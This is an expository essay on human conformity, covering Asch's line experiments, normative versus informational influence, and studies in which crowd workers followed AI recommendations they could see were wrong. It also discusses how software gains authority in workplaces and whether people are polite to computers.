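# Normative Pressure and Conformity to Algorithmic Recommendations

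## Why people agree with answers they know are wrong

Conformity is the adjustment of what a person says, does or believes to match other people. Social psychologists have studied it in the laboratory since the early twentieth century, and their best-known result is that adults will sometimes publicly give an answer they can see is wrong when everyone before them has given it. One explanation is normative pressure, the social discomfort of disagreeing, which people can feel regardless of who they think is right. More recently, Yotam Liel and Lior Zalmanson have argued that the same pressure acts on people who take advice from software. They argue that algorithms have legitimate standing at work and in society, so people feel uncomfortable disagreeing with them and go along to escape the discomfort. Their central idea comes from experiments that psychologists ran on American students in the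 1950s.

### Asch's line experiment

*Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) gives the fullest description of the most famous of these experiments. Solomon Asch, a psychologist at Swarthmore College, had a student come to a classroom for what sounded like a simple test of visual judgment. Seven to nine other students were already there. The experimenter placed two white cards at the front of the room. One card showed a single vertical line. The other showed three lines numbered 1 to 3, one equal to the single line and the other two plainly longer or shorter. The students took turns calling out the number of the matching line. The newcomer always ended up in the second-to-last seat, so he heard nearly everyone else answer before he spoke.

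The other students were confederates, secretly working with the experimenter. They answered correctly on 6 of the 18 rounds, including the first two. On the other 12, the critical trials, they all gave the same wrong answer, choosing a line that differed from the standard by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. To avoid bullying, Asch told the confederates to speak clearly and firmly but not to look at the newcomer or act surprised at his answers, and the experimenter wrote down every answer without comment.

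To find out how hard the task was, Asch had 37 other students write down their answers with no majority to hear. Thirty-five of them made no mistakes, and the error rate was 0.7 percent. Among the 123 students who faced a majority, the error rate on critical trials was 36.8 percent. (A small share of those errors were compromises: when the majority chose the worst line, a student sometimes picked the one in between.)

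Students varied widely around that average. Twenty-nine of the 123 never gave way, six gave way on all 12 critical trials, and the rest fell in between. Students mostly settled on a course early and kept to it. The BPS, Britain's professional body for psychologists, described a survey by Griggs of 20 recent textbooks. Sixteen gave the share of students who conformed at least once, about 75 percent, but none gave the share who defied the majority at least once, which was 95 percent. Asch stressed that most answers were correct, and took this as evidence that what the students saw influenced them more than what they heard.

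### What made people yield more or less

Asch then changed one feature of the situation at a time, including the number of people who contradicted the student. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reports that students erred 3.6 percent of the time with one opponent, 13.6 percent with two and 31.8 percent with three. The rate changed little with larger groups, reaching 37.1 percent with seven opponents and 31.2 percent with fifteen. Many students told Asch they suspected the others were just following the first speaker. A student who believed this would have little reason to find fifteen opponents more convincing than three, so the plateau does not prove that the students were not weighing evidence.

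Among majorities of three or more, unanimity mattered far more than size. When one other person in the room gave correct answers, students erred only a quarter as often. Such an ally both confirms what the student sees and spares him from dissenting alone. To separate these effects, Asch had the dissenter choose a line even further from the standard than the majority's choice. Errors still dropped to 9 percent, although nobody else had given the correct answer. This could still be because students treated the others' answers as evidence, since disagreement among the others shows that at least some of them are unreliable. But the result fits better with the idea that the hard part was being the only one to disagree.

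In another version, the ally answered correctly for six critical trials and then joined the majority, and the student's errors jumped to about the level of students who never had an ally. Errors rose less when the ally left the room for an appointment with the dean.

Asch tested the effect of having to disagree aloud most directly by letting some students answer on paper. He arranged for 14 students to arrive "late", told each that he could not join the speaking order, and asked him to write down his answers when his turn came. These students saw the same lines and heard the same wrong answers, but erred on 12.5 percent of critical trials, about a third of the rate for students who spoke aloud. Because there were so few participants, Asch did not claim that the difference was statistically conclusive, although he thought the pattern left little doubt. All but one of the students assumed that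 the experimenter would compare their written answers with the majority's, so some of the remaining errors may also have come from social pressure.

Asch interviewed each student after the session, and these interviews are the part of his work most relevant to later research on machines. Some of those who yielded had quickly decided that they must be mistaken. They often still saw the lines correctly but no longer trusted what they saw. Asch called this yielding at the level of judgment. Others knew the majority was wrong and agreed anyway, which he called yielding at the level of action. One of them, asked about his main concern during the experiment, answered, "To merge into the group." A very few students seemed sincerely unaware that they had yielded.

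Asch's interviews complicate the simple theory that discomfort produces agreement. Of 44 students whom he asked whether the disagreements had concerned them, 82 percent said yes, but they were no more likely to have yielded than those who said no. Temptation to agree did differ between the groups, with 85 percent of those who yielded admitting to it, compared with 45 percent of those who stayed independent. Asch concluded that nearly everyone found the conflict unpleasant and that people differed in how they dealt with it. The students were recalling their feelings and had a motive to excuse themselves, so their answers are limited evidence. Still, they suggest that showing disagreement feels bad is not enough to show that the feeling changes decisions.

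### Normative and informational influence

Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two kinds of social influence in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), and psychologists still use their terms. They defined normative influence as influence to conform with the positive expectations of another, who can be a person, a group or oneself. Positive expectations are those that feel good to meet and alienating to disappoint. Informational influence is influence to accept what one learns from another as evidence about reality.

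Suppose a new warehouse employee counts 48 boxes on a shelf but writes down 50 after three colleagues have each reported 50. She may think it more likely that she missed two boxes than that all three of them made the same mistake, which would be informational influence. Or she may be quite sure of her 48 but not want to correct everybody in her first week. She writes down 50 in both cases, but if her manager asks her privately that evening how many boxes there were, she will say 50 if the others convinced her and 48 if they did not.

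Psychologists distinguish private acceptance, in which a person agrees because her own view has changed, from public compliance, in which she agrees openly but keeps her own view. *Influencing and Conforming*, a chapter of an open social-psychology textbook, links informational influence to private acceptance, and normative influence to the wish to belong and be accepted. Informational influence usually leads to acceptance and normative influence to compliance, but someone who complies in public for long enough may come to agree privately. The types of influence are causes of agreement, while acceptance and compliance describe what the person ends up believing.

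Deutsch and Gerard tested their distinction on 101 students at New York University, using Asch's lines. Each student went through the series twice, once with the lines in view and once from memory, for a total of 24 critical trials. Some students sat in a room with three confederates and answered aloud. Others sat behind partitions, pressed buttons, and saw lights that supposedly showed three other participants' answers but that the experimenters controlled. Students who answered aloud made 7.1 errors on average, and those behind partitions made 5.9.

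Other students sat behind the same partitions but were told that they were one of twenty groups and that the five groups with the fewest errors would win theater tickets. These students averaged 12.5 errors, more than twice as many as those in the ordinary partitioned condition, even though the prize rewarded accuracy. Seven of the 15 mentioned, without prompting, a sense of obligation to the others, while nobody in the ordinary partitioned condition did. Deutsch and Gerard saw this as strong evidence of normative influence, because the lines and lights were the same and only the sense of membership had changed.

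Writing an answer down beforehand made people conform less. Students behind partitions who wrote their own judgment on paper before lights showed them the others' answers averaged 1.4 errors. Those who wrote on an erasable pad and wiped it after each round averaged 3.9. Deutsch and Gerard suggested that people also feel expected to stand by their own judgment, especially when others might see what they wrote.

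### How much of the effect was informational?

Deutsch and Gerard also raised the most serious objection to the popular reading of Asch, arguing that earlier experiments on "group" influence, including his, could be explained largely without normative influence. The student knows that the question has one right answer, that the others can see the lines as well as he can, and that they all agree. Deutsch and Gerard remarked that with his eyes shut, he might safely stake his life on the others being right. Their own results are consistent with this explanation, since moving students behind partitions removed only about one error in six.

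Asch's data give the objection some help. In one variation he altered the size of the majority's mistake. When the lines differed by a quarter of an inch students erred 57 percent of the time, and when they differed by three quarters of an inch, 26 percent. People who were only avoiding embarrassment would have less reason to care how close the call was. (They might care a little, because a large lie is harder to tell.)

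There are several replies, and together they seem to me too strong to dismiss normative influence as a minor ingredient.

One explanation is that many students, according to questionnaires, had not realized that the partitions made their answers anonymous. Deutsch and Gerard expected that full anonymity would have widened the gap. Asch's finding that written answers cut errors by about two thirds fits that expectation, as does later work. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (Capuano and Chekroun, 2024) covered 48 articles published since 2004, including experiments by Pinel and colleagues and by Aramovich and colleagues in which people conformed more in public than in private. In the experiment by Aramovich and colleagues, on opinions about torture, the majority's influence also persisted in the opinions people gave afterwards, so compliance and acceptance can occur together.

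*Norm compliance affects perceptual decisions through modulation of a starting point bias* (Toelch, Panizza and Heekeren, 2018) reports a more recent experiment that held the information constant and varied only the social demand. Sixty-nine people judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right, and arrows on the screen showed what two other players had supposedly chosen. Before some trials, participants saw a rule to either match the others or go against them. Following or breaking the rule could change the other players' pay but never the participant's own, and answering correctly was always the best policy for everyone. Even so, the arrows pulled answers more strongly under the rule to match and less strongly under the rule to differ. The researchers fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold for one answer or the other. In this model, the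 norm moved the starting point, so participants needed less evidence to choose the answer it favored. The result shows that a social demand can shift even a perceptual choice when the evidence stays the same, although an explicit rule that affects other people's pay is quite different from the fear of looking odd.

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's experiment in Switzerland with 210 participants, each facing five confederates. The error rate was 33 percent, close to the original, but fell to 25 percent when participants were paid for correct answers. So at least some participants had been giving wrong answers that they could correct when paid for accuracy. The remaining errors are harder to interpret, because someone who believes the majority will follow it even when paid for accuracy, and someone who dreads standing out may find the payment too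 small.

Franzen and Mader also found 38 percent conformity on political statements, which, unlike line lengths, cannot be measured. Of the personality traits they examined, only openness to experience was convincingly related to conformity, so the large differences between individuals remain mostly unexplained.

There is little doubt that people conform to a group's wrong answers. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 studies from 17 countries that used versions of Asch's task. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and it tended to be higher in collectivist countries, whose cultures put more weight on the group than on the individual. The Swiss result does not contradict the American decline, since it comes from one laboratory in another country. Capuano and Chekroun cite a later meta-analysis of 125 studies with an average effect size of 0.89,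 which is large by the usual conventions of psychology. The meta-analyses cannot establish a fixed division between normative and informational influence, because the proportions evidently depend on who is watching, how clear the facts are and what the person owes to the others.

### Why a machine is a puzzling source of pressure

An algorithmic recommendation is an answer or course of action that software proposes and a person may accept or reject. A person who gives up her own judgment to match the recommendation shows algorithmic conformity. If her own judgment would have been better, she also shows overreliance, whatever her motive. She may have trusted the software too much, or she may have known her own judgment was better and followed the recommendation anyway.

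Trusting a machine too much is easy to understand as informational influence. Deutsch and Gerard explained the term by imagining someone who judges which of two lines is longer in the Müller-Lyer illusion, where arrowheads make equal lines look unequal, and then learns that a supposedly infallible measuring instrument gave a different answer. They thought the instrument might well change the person's mind, but that its influence could hardly count as normative "except in the most indirect sense".

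The students in Asch's experiments were afraid that the others would find them peculiar, laugh at them or feel sorry for them. Software does none of these things, and it cannot exclude anyone from a group or hold a grudge. Yet workers in image-classification experiments have accepted an AI's answers even when they could see that the answers were wrong. Researchers have also replaced the confederates with robots to test whether people yield to them.

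A machine may be able to exert normative pressure without rewarding or punishing anyone, since Asch's majority did neither. Asch wrote that whatever pressure a student felt "grew solely within himself", out of what he imagined the others would think. Deutsch and Gerard also allowed that people can conform to their own expectations. An employee who believes that a competent worker follows the system, or that her manager expects her to, could therefore feel uneasy about contradicting it even though she knows the software has no opinion of her.

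## Experiments in which workers followed an AI they could see was wrong

While both were at Tel Aviv University, Liel and Zalmanson began testing whether software could replace Asch's confederates. They published a short conference paper in 2020, presented longer versions in 2023 and 2024, and published a journal article in 2025. The work also became Liel's doctoral dissertation. The later versions appear to add studies to the earlier ones, so their samples probably overlap and should not be added together.

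### What the workers did

In *What If an AI Told You That 2 + 2 Is 5?*, Liel and Zalmanson (2020) recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do short tasks for small payments. The workers made simple perceptual judgments, chosen so that an algorithm's mistakes would be fairly easy to see. The researchers gave them misleading advice, which the workers believed an AI had calculated, and measured how far they followed it. In early results, this advice was highly persuasive, even compared with advice presented as coming from a crowd.

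Advice from a crowd is a demanding comparison for advice from an AI because it shows workers what several people think. This makes it the closest written equivalent of Asch's majority, although none of those people are in the room.

Liel and Zalmanson (2023), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgement*, reported three studies with 1,085 participants. Workers followed clearly wrong algorithmic recommendations on 8.8 to 26.5 percent of tasks. They were also more likely to follow a recommendation from an algorithm than an identical one from humans.

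The recommendations had to be identical because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Someone might accept "motorcycle" as the label for a photograph of a bicycle but reject "teapot". Similarly, in Asch's line experiments, small errors by the majority misled students about twice as often as large ones. If the AI had suggested "motorcycle" and the humans "teapot", the AI would have looked more persuasive simply because its answer was more plausible. With the same wrong answer in both conditions, only the supposed source can explain the difference in how often people followed it.

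*Turning Off Your Better Judgment* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2025) covers four studies in which 1,445 crowd workers did simple image-classification tasks. Substantial percentages of them followed wrong AI recommendations, although participants could do the tasks perfectly without help.

### Why the task had to be easy

Workers' mistakes are easier to interpret when the task is easy, but most research on bad advice from machines uses difficult problems.

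Suppose 100 workers each label ten photographs as showing a bus, a bicycle or a boat. Without advice, they make 5 mistakes in 1,000 answers, an error rate of 0.5 percent. Another 100 workers label the same photographs with an AI's suggestion beside each one, and the suggestion is wrong for four of the ten. These workers give 400 answers for those four photographs (the critical trials), and 80 match the wrong suggestion. At the unaided error rate, about 2 of the 400 answers would have been wrong anyway, so the advice caused at least 78 of the 80 errors.

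Now suppose the photographs show moles, and the workers have to say whether each one is cancerous. Without advice they get 120 of 400 answers wrong (30 percent), and with wrong advice they get 180 wrong. The advice has added 60 errors, but nobody can tell which of the 180 they are. The workers who changed their minds may also have been sensible to do so, since they know little about moles and could expect the software to be more accurate.

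In *When Algorithms Lead & Humans Follow*, a talk on the same research, Zalmanson (2024) reserves the term "algorithmic conformity" for following obviously wrong advice on easy tasks. When a task is complex, people may reasonably assume that the algorithm is more capable than they are, and Zalmanson calls their adherence "justifiable" even if the advice turns out to be wrong.

An easy task rules out inability as the cause of the errors, but it does not show that each worker saw the right answer and then gave the wrong one. In the invented example, 15 workers who accepted every suggestion without looking at the photographs would account for 60 of the 80 errors. They would also get the other six photographs right, so those answers would not reveal that they hadn't looked. Liel and Zalmanson acknowledge that earlier research attributed overreliance partly to a wish to save attention.

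Workers who look carefully may also doubt that they have understood the task. Someone who sees a bicycle next to the suggestion "boat" will hardly conclude that it is a boat, but she may wonder whether she has misread the instructions. If the suggestion is "motorcycle", she may wonder whether this employer puts electric bicycles in that category. Labeling jobs often have conventions that an outsider would not guess. The suggestion could then be an unusual kind of informational influence, because she would treat it as evidence of what the employer counts as correct, not of what the picture shows. The unaided workers' perfect performance makes this less likely, since they evidently understood the categories, but they also saw no suggestion that might have made them doubt their understanding.

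### How many workers conformed

The published summaries differ on whether the conformity rate is a share of tasks or of participants. Liel and Zalmanson reported in 2023 that workers conformed on 8.8 to 26.5 percent of tasks. AIMLAB, the research laboratory Zalmanson heads, wrote in February 2026 that 19 to 26.5 percent of participants had conformed across the four experiments.

The share of wrong recommendations that workers follow is different from the share of workers who follow them. If 200 workers each receive four wrong recommendations and follow 26.5 percent of the total, they follow 212 out of 800. Perhaps 53 workers, about a quarter, followed all four and the rest followed none, in which case an employer could try to identify the people who conform. Or perhaps all 200 followed one and 12 of them followed a second, in which case replacing individuals would achieve little because every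 worker conforms occasionally.

Both ranges end at 26.5, so their upper ends probably describe the same result. The conference abstract is the safer source for the unit, because it is the researchers' own scholarly account, while the laboratory's item is a short news notice. If the figure is a share of tasks, the share of workers who conformed at least once could be much higher, as it was in Asch's experiment.

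On the same reading, workers rejected the wrong advice on at least 73.5 percent of tasks. So, as in Asch's experiment, people who could see the right answer gave it most of the time.

The rates are lower than Asch's, but the gap is weak evidence that machines exert less pressure than people, because Asch's students spoke aloud in front of the majority, while the crowd workers sat alone at a computer. Asch's students who answered on paper had an error rate of 12.5 percent, well within the range for workers who saw the AI's wrong answers. The tasks and populations differ too much for a closer comparison.

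### Why the AI outdid human advisers

People in these experiments followed software more than they followed other people, but they could still have been trying to avoid the discomfort of disagreement. The human advisers were not present and the worker would never meet them, so they could no more embarrass the worker than the software could. Asch's students had hardly yielded to a single opponent, even one sitting in the same room.

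The comparison shows that the label on the advice matters, but not why, because changing it from "human" to "AI" can change two beliefs at once. People may think an AI is better than humans at classifying images, and so treat its answer as stronger evidence. They may also think the AI has a more official place in the job, so that contradicting it feels more like breaking a rule.

Zalmanson reports that in a later experiment, workers also conformed when the task was to recognize the sentiment in a face, which people consider less suitable for AI. If workers followed the AI only because they thought it was better at the job, conformity should have largely disappeared here. Zalmanson attributes the conformity in this experiment to the formal authority that workers saw in the algorithm, such as possible control over rewards or penalties. This is some of the better evidence in the research program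 that belief in the machine's skill is not the only cause. It is weaker than it would be for line lengths or bicycles, because facial expressions are ambiguous and a worker may be unsure whether a face looks annoyed or tired.

### What changed when the decision mattered

Liel and Zalmanson reported in 2023 that workers conformed less when they thought their decisions had a high real-life impact. The finding also appears in the talk and in the journal article.

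Conformity fell as the stakes rose. If many workers had sincerely believed that the AI classified images better than they did, conformity would have tended to rise, because workers who learned that a mistake could hurt someone would have had more reason to choose the answer they thought was more likely to be right. At least some workers must therefore have been able to find the right answer and had been giving it up for some other reason.

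That reason could have been discomfort. A worker might put up with an awkward disagreement to protect a stranger from harm, but not to correct the label on a picture nobody will look at again. Paying Franzen and Mader's participants for correct answers had a similar effect.

AIMLAB presents the effect of real-life impact as a sign that AI exerts normative influence, but on its own the effect could be explained equally well by effort. People look harder at a picture when the answer matters, and a worker who looks will notice the mistake. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need to know whether the workers in the low-impact condition had seen the right answer. The researcher could record how long they looked at each image, or ask them afterwards, in private and with a payment for accuracy, what the image had shown.

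Either explanation is bad news for employers who rely on people to catch software errors. Much of this work is repetitive, and workers rarely learn the result of any one decision. A content moderator approving her four-hundredth image of the day is probably closer to the low-impact condition than to the high-impact one.

### From perceived skill to discomfort

The evidence most specific to normative pressure comes from workers' reports of their feelings. Liel and Zalmanson measured normative pressure as discomfort at disagreeing with the AI and found that it partially mediated overreliance, meaning that discomfort statistically accounted for part, but not all, of the tendency to follow the wrong advice.

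Liel and Zalmanson found a link between discomfort and conformity, whereas in Asch's interviews unease explained little about who gave in. But conformity could instead lead people to report discomfort, if those who have just followed bad advice explain it to themselves by recalling how uncomfortable it would have been to object.

The researchers' explanation also changed between 2024 and 2025. In the talk, Zalmanson said the main experiment showed that workers conformed because they believed algorithms have superior capabilities, and that formal authority amplified this conformity. The journal article instead proposes normative pressure as a new mechanism, in contrast to the informational explanation that earlier research favored. The talk reports 1,449 participants and the article 1,445, so both probably describe largely the same people.

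The two explanations are compatible. Partial mediation allows for other causes, and a worker can both respect the AI's ability and feel uneasy about contradicting it. The article also retains the idea of formal authority, attributing the pressure to the legitimacy that algorithms have within social or work-related structures. Still, the change of emphasis is a reason for caution. If researchers who know the data well can attribute the same behavior first mainly to perceived competence and then partly to discomfort, the behavior alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations. Evidence for normative pressure has to come from the measure of discomfort and from experiments that vary the pressure directly.

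### Were the workers pleasing the requester?

Crowd workers have a practical reason to agree with the AI. On Mechanical Turk, the person or company that posts a task, called the requester, can reject a worker's answers and refuse to pay for them, and workers with many rejections lose access to other jobs. A worker who sees an AI's suggestion next to an image will probably assume that the requester put it there. She may then decide it is safer to agree, because she thinks the requester trusts the AI or will even use its answers to grade hers.

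If the workers were obeying their boss, the experiments may show nothing about algorithms, because they might have followed suggestions from any source the boss chose.

How damaging this is depends on why the worker agreed. If she worked out that disagreement might cost her ten cents, felt no discomfort, and would have done the same had the grading been fully automatic and no person would ever see her answers, she was responding to a financial incentive. Calling that normative pressure would stretch the term to cover anything people do because they are paid for it. But if she agreed because contradicting the requester's system felt presumptuous, she was conforming to what she thought another person expected of her, which is how Deutsch and Gerard defined normative influence. This would be normative pressure that ultimately came from the requester and reached her through the software.

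This second worker fits easily into Liel and Zalmanson's theory, which attributes the pressure to the algorithm's place within a structure of work. In ordinary jobs, too, a nurse or loan officer who hesitates to contradict a system knows that the hospital or bank chose it. An experiment that removed every trace of an employer would be cleaner, but it would also remove much of what gives workplace software its authority.

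Workers followed the AI's advice more than the human advice, which counts against the objection. The requester presumably supplied both, so a simple wish to agree with whatever the requester provides would have produced equal conformity. (Workers may have assumed that the requester had invested more in the AI and cared more about its answers, but defending the objection this way requires an extra assumption.) However, Zalmanson reports that conformity rose when the experimenters made the AI's formal authority more explicit. Workers evidently respond to signs that the system might affect their rewards, as the financial version of the objection predicts.

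### When an employer can see who follows the AI

If workers follow an AI to please the employer who provides it, they should follow it more when the employer can see them doing so. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) reports a field experiment that came close to testing this and found the opposite.

Almog hired 450 freelancers in the United States through Upwork, another online labor market, to categorize images for about half an hour. The employer was called BuildingAI and its website advertised AI annotation services, so workers had good reason to think it favored AI. Each worker gave an initial answer, saw the AI's recommendation and could then switch. The job paid $10. A human-resources specialist would review the results and advise which 30 percent of workers to invite back to repeat the job for $20.

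In the control group, the specialist saw only how many of a worker's final answers were correct. In another group, the specialist also saw how often the worker had changed an answer to match the AI, and the workers knew this. Workers in the control group switched to the AI's answer in about 30.5 percent of cases, compared with 26.2 percent for those whose switching was visible. The second group was also less accurate, at 76.4 percent compared with 79.1 percent, because its workers rejected advice that would have helped them. They spent about two seconds longer on their initial answers, but those answers were no more accurate.

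All the workers knew that the specialist had been told to judge them on how accurate they were likely to be in another round of the same AI-assisted task. By that criterion, using the AI well should not have hurt anyone's evaluation. Almog also told some workers that the specialist had been assured they had good records on Upwork, but this did not restore their willingness to switch.

The workers feared looking unsure of themselves. After the task, they could choose a trait for the employer to emphasize in public feedback on their profiles: effort, skill or confidence in their own judgment. When the feedback would also show whether their AI use was above or below average, the share who chose confidence more than doubled. The fear had some basis. Almog later had returning workers rate one another, with each rater's pay depending on their partner's accuracy. On average, raters penalized three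 additional switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer.

Almog ran a companion experiment on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports that people took less AI advice when others could see them taking it, even though the impression they made did not affect their pay. This reduced their chances of earning a bonus for good performance.

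These results count against the idea that workers automatically agree with an employer's AI to please the employer. They also fit poorly with a simple version of Liel and Zalmanson's theory, in which algorithms have so much standing at work that people are uncomfortable contradicting them. If that were true, it would be surprising that workers were embarrassed to be seen agreeing with one.

Part of the explanation is that Almog's specialist saw how often workers abandoned their first answer, so agreeing with the AI looked like a change of mind. Deutsch and Gerard's students likewise held to judgments they had written down beforehand. The social pressure in Almog's experiment favored independence. The AI's advice was also usually worth taking, so the experiment measured workers' reluctance to accept good advice rather than how readily they would accept a label they could see was wrong.

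An experiment could help separate the requester's influence from the software's by keeping the wrong suggestions the same and changing what workers are told about the AI. One group would be told that the requester had built it and would see every disagreement. A second group would be told that an outside company had supplied it, that the requester would never see whether they had agreed with it, and that people had already checked the correct answers by hand. If conformity nearly vanished in the second group, the requester's influence would explain most of the conformity in the first. If many workers in the second group still labeled the bicycle a boat and said it had felt wrong to overrule the system, they would have to be giving the software itself some authority.

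## Why a machine's advice can feel binding

Suppose a warehouse employee counts 48 boxes, but her scanner shows 50. She may write down 50 because the scanner usually counts better than she does. Or she may be sure of her 48 but write down 50 because the company treats the scanner's figure as the official count, and entering a different number would feel like overstepping. The scanner has authority in both cases, but once she knows it is wrong, only its official status still gives her a reason to defer to it.

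### Official standing and expertise

Liel and Zalmanson named two kinds of authority in the title of a 2024 conference paper, *Between Formal Authority and Authority of Competence*. A source has authority of competence when people think it knows better than they do. It has formal authority when it holds a recognized position over them, as a manager does, and can perhaps reward or penalize them. Organizations give software its formal authority. When a hospital installs a program that ranks patients by urgency, nurses may take the ranking as the hospital's view of whom to treat first.

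Authority of competence works through informational influence, so it should stop influencing the employee once she has counted again and is certain of 48. The company's rule about the official count still applies after her recount. Formal authority is therefore clearly normative, and a better candidate for explaining why people follow advice they can see is wrong.

Authority of competence can produce normative pressure too, but only where people also believe they owe experts some deference. A patient who notices that her doctor has misread her date of birth may find it awkward to say so, although medical expertise has no bearing on when she was born. The awkwardness comes from a social rule about how to treat experts.

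Liel and Zalmanson trace the pressure to legitimacy, the belief that a source has a rightful place in making a decision and that people ought to heed it. In *Computer says no*, a doctoral dissertation at Leiden University, Weggemans (2025) similarly describes digital authority as an unequal relationship in which a person feels she ought to listen to a technology. If the technology forces her to comply, Weggemans calls this coercion, not authority. A crowd worker who agrees with an AI purely to protect her pay is closer to being coerced. However, Weggemans also thinks the possibility of coercion helps sustain authority, which blurs the line between the two. A worker may heed a system partly because it could penalize her, without working out the likely penalty each time.

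Some software has a manager's powers, so the workers it supervises have good reason to see it as their boss. In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, Zalmanson said that algorithms increasingly assign tasks, monitor performance and even enforce discipline. For most workers supervised by an algorithm, as at Uber, the main human contact is technical support, whose staff explain the system's decisions and occasionally override them.

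The best evidence that formal authority matters is still Zalmanson's finding that workers conformed more when experimenters made the AI's authority more explicit. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between how much authority workers saw in the AI and how often they followed it. But making the authority explicit could also have made the AI seem more competent, since an employer would be unlikely to give a bad classifier control over pay.

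This problem is older than AI advice. *Algorithmic authority* (2010), a blog post responding to the writer Clay Shirky, distinguishes trust in a person one knows from trust in a social position or role. Shirky had given the example of an institution certifying his knowledge of Eastern Europe. The certificate gives him a position, but it is also evidence that he knows something. Similarly, when an organization installs software, staff learn that it wants them to use the software and that somebody there presumably thought it was good.

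A cleaner experiment would separate the two kinds of authority. Researchers could tell one group of workers that the suggestions come from the company's official system, and that it makes about as many mistakes as the average worker. Another group would hear that the suggestions come from a highly accurate prototype the company does not use. Both groups would see the same obviously wrong labels. If the first group conformed more, that would suggest official standing matters apart from skill.

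Airoldi (2023) observes in *Computational authority in platform society* that automated decisions also keep strong authority despite documented failures and biases. This suggests that their authority rests on more than a record of accuracy, though many people have never heard of the failures, and others may reasonably think that human decision-makers do worse.

### Officials who ignored the software and officials who never checked it

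Installing software does not by itself give it authority. Kentucky judges had a risk-assessment tool that estimated the chance that a defendant would flee or commit another crime, but most dismissed it while its use was optional. In 2011 the state passed a law requiring judges to consult the tool before deciding whether to detain a defendant until trial. Lawmakers hoped the requirement would stop judges from dismissing it.

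Drawing on research by Megan Stevenson, Weggemans reports that judges would have released 90 percent of defendants without requiring money if they had always deferred to the tool, but they granted such release in fewer than a third of cases. Within a few years, the release rate was lower than before the law.

The law obliged judges to consult the tool but left the decision to them, so their formal authority was greater than the software's. In a survey Weggemans cites, judges also generally believed that their judgment was more accurate than a risk-assessment tool's. Liel and Zalmanson's crowd workers, by contrast, were anonymous and easy to replace, and the advice came with a task somebody else had designed. If formal authority depends on the relative standing of the person and the system, the same software should put more pressure on a temporary clerk than on a judge.

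The Kentucky bail decisions test this idea only indirectly, because a judge cannot simply see the right answer. The judges could sincerely think the tool was wrong, and no majority of colleagues was telling them to follow it.

A case from Washington State provides little evidence about pressure, although it looks like much better evidence of software's power. In December 2015 the governor announced that the prison department's software had miscalculated some sentences over thirteen years. The state had released more than 3,200 prisoners too early. An assault victim's family had discovered the error after noticing that the attacker was due for release before the court-ordered date. When a state senate committee asked the head of the department why officials had never checked the calculations, he said he did not believe any system existed that would catch such a mistake.

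The Washington officials relied on the software for years, but Weggemans does not indicate that they noticed the wrong dates and felt unable to object. They did not check the dates, and people do not need normative pressure to accept a number that seems right.

Weggemans also recounts how Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, saw a computer report five incoming American missiles in 1983. Protocol required him to report the attack, but he told his superior that the system had malfunctioned, a guess he put at 50-50. He was right. The satellite system had registered sunlight on clouds as a launch. Petrov recalled that his armchair "felt like a red-hot frying pan" and that he felt unable to stand. He was contradicting an official system, but he was also risking his country's destruction. Discomfort at disagreeing with a machine can be fear of being wrong, which people would feel even if nobody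 cared whether they agreed with it.

It is also unclear whether people in such situations respond to the software or to the organization behind it. A driver who stops at a red light may do so out of respect for the authorities that installed it, or fear of a fine. Weggemans raises this objection and replies that people treat the words and sounds of digital technology as the technology's own, even though a programmer is responsible for them. Either kind of response could make disagreement uncomfortable, but the remedies would differ. If nurses deferred to a program because of the hospital's authority, the hospital could help by telling them that it expected them to contradict the program when they thought it was wrong. This would help less if the nurses were responding to the program itself.

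### Politeness to computers

The best-known evidence that people respond socially to machines themselves concerns politeness. People tend to be kinder about someone's work when that person asks for their opinion than when somebody else does. Reeves and Nass (1996) gave the example of a reader who, if they phoned to ask how well she liked their book, would probably say it was fine, but might be less positive with another caller. They argued that people are polite to computers in the same way.

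Their wider thesis, known as "computers are social actors", holds that people automatically apply social rules to computers even though they know computers are not people. Reeves and Nass offered an evolutionary explanation. For most of human history, only living creatures, and mostly other humans, showed complex social behavior, so human brains developed quick reactions to it but no separate reactions for machines.

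*Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) reports two studies, the first with 30 students. A text-based computer presented facts about American culture, tested the students and showed them how they had done. It also displayed praise for its own teaching, so that the polite response would be obvious. Some students then rated the computer on the same machine, while others used an identical machine or paper. To keep the program impersonal, the researchers gave it no face or voice and had it refer to itself as "this computer" rather than "I".

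Students who answered on the same computer gave higher ratings, with an average of 5.6 compared with 4.5 on the different one, and their ratings varied less. The researchers read the lower variation as a sign of white lies, because honest opinions tend to differ more. A second study, with another 30 participants and computers that used voices, had the same result. Someone who hesitates to criticize a computer on its own screen might also hesitate to reject an answer displayed there.

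In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the text-based experiment with 132 participants from Radboud University in the Netherlands, using the original script and content but leaving out the paper questionnaire. The average rating was 5.7 on both the same computer and the different one, and the variation was about equal. The original comparison had involved only 20 students, so the replication was much better able to detect an effect of the size first reported.

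Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to technology only while it is new. The students of the early 1990s used computers regularly, but mostly for e-mail and word processing, so a computer that praised its own teaching would have surprised them. Alternatively, the original study may have overestimated the effect because it had ten students per group.

A third explanation is that the politeness effect still exists but the experiment couldn't detect it. Heyselaar notes that today's participants may assume that all computers are connected, so they may have expected the first computer to have access to the answers they gave on the second. They would then have been polite on both. The ratings fit this explanation well, since both groups' averages were close to the polite group's 5.6 in the original experiment and well above the other group's 4.5. But the match could easily be a coincidence,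 because the two experiments tested different students in different countries, three decades apart.

Age may matter as well. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, a preprint, reports this social response to computers among older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51, but not among adults aged 18 to 29. The 43-to-51 group is close to the generation of the original students. The preprint attributes the difference to familiarity, which would make the response a habit of people who grew up before computers were everywhere.

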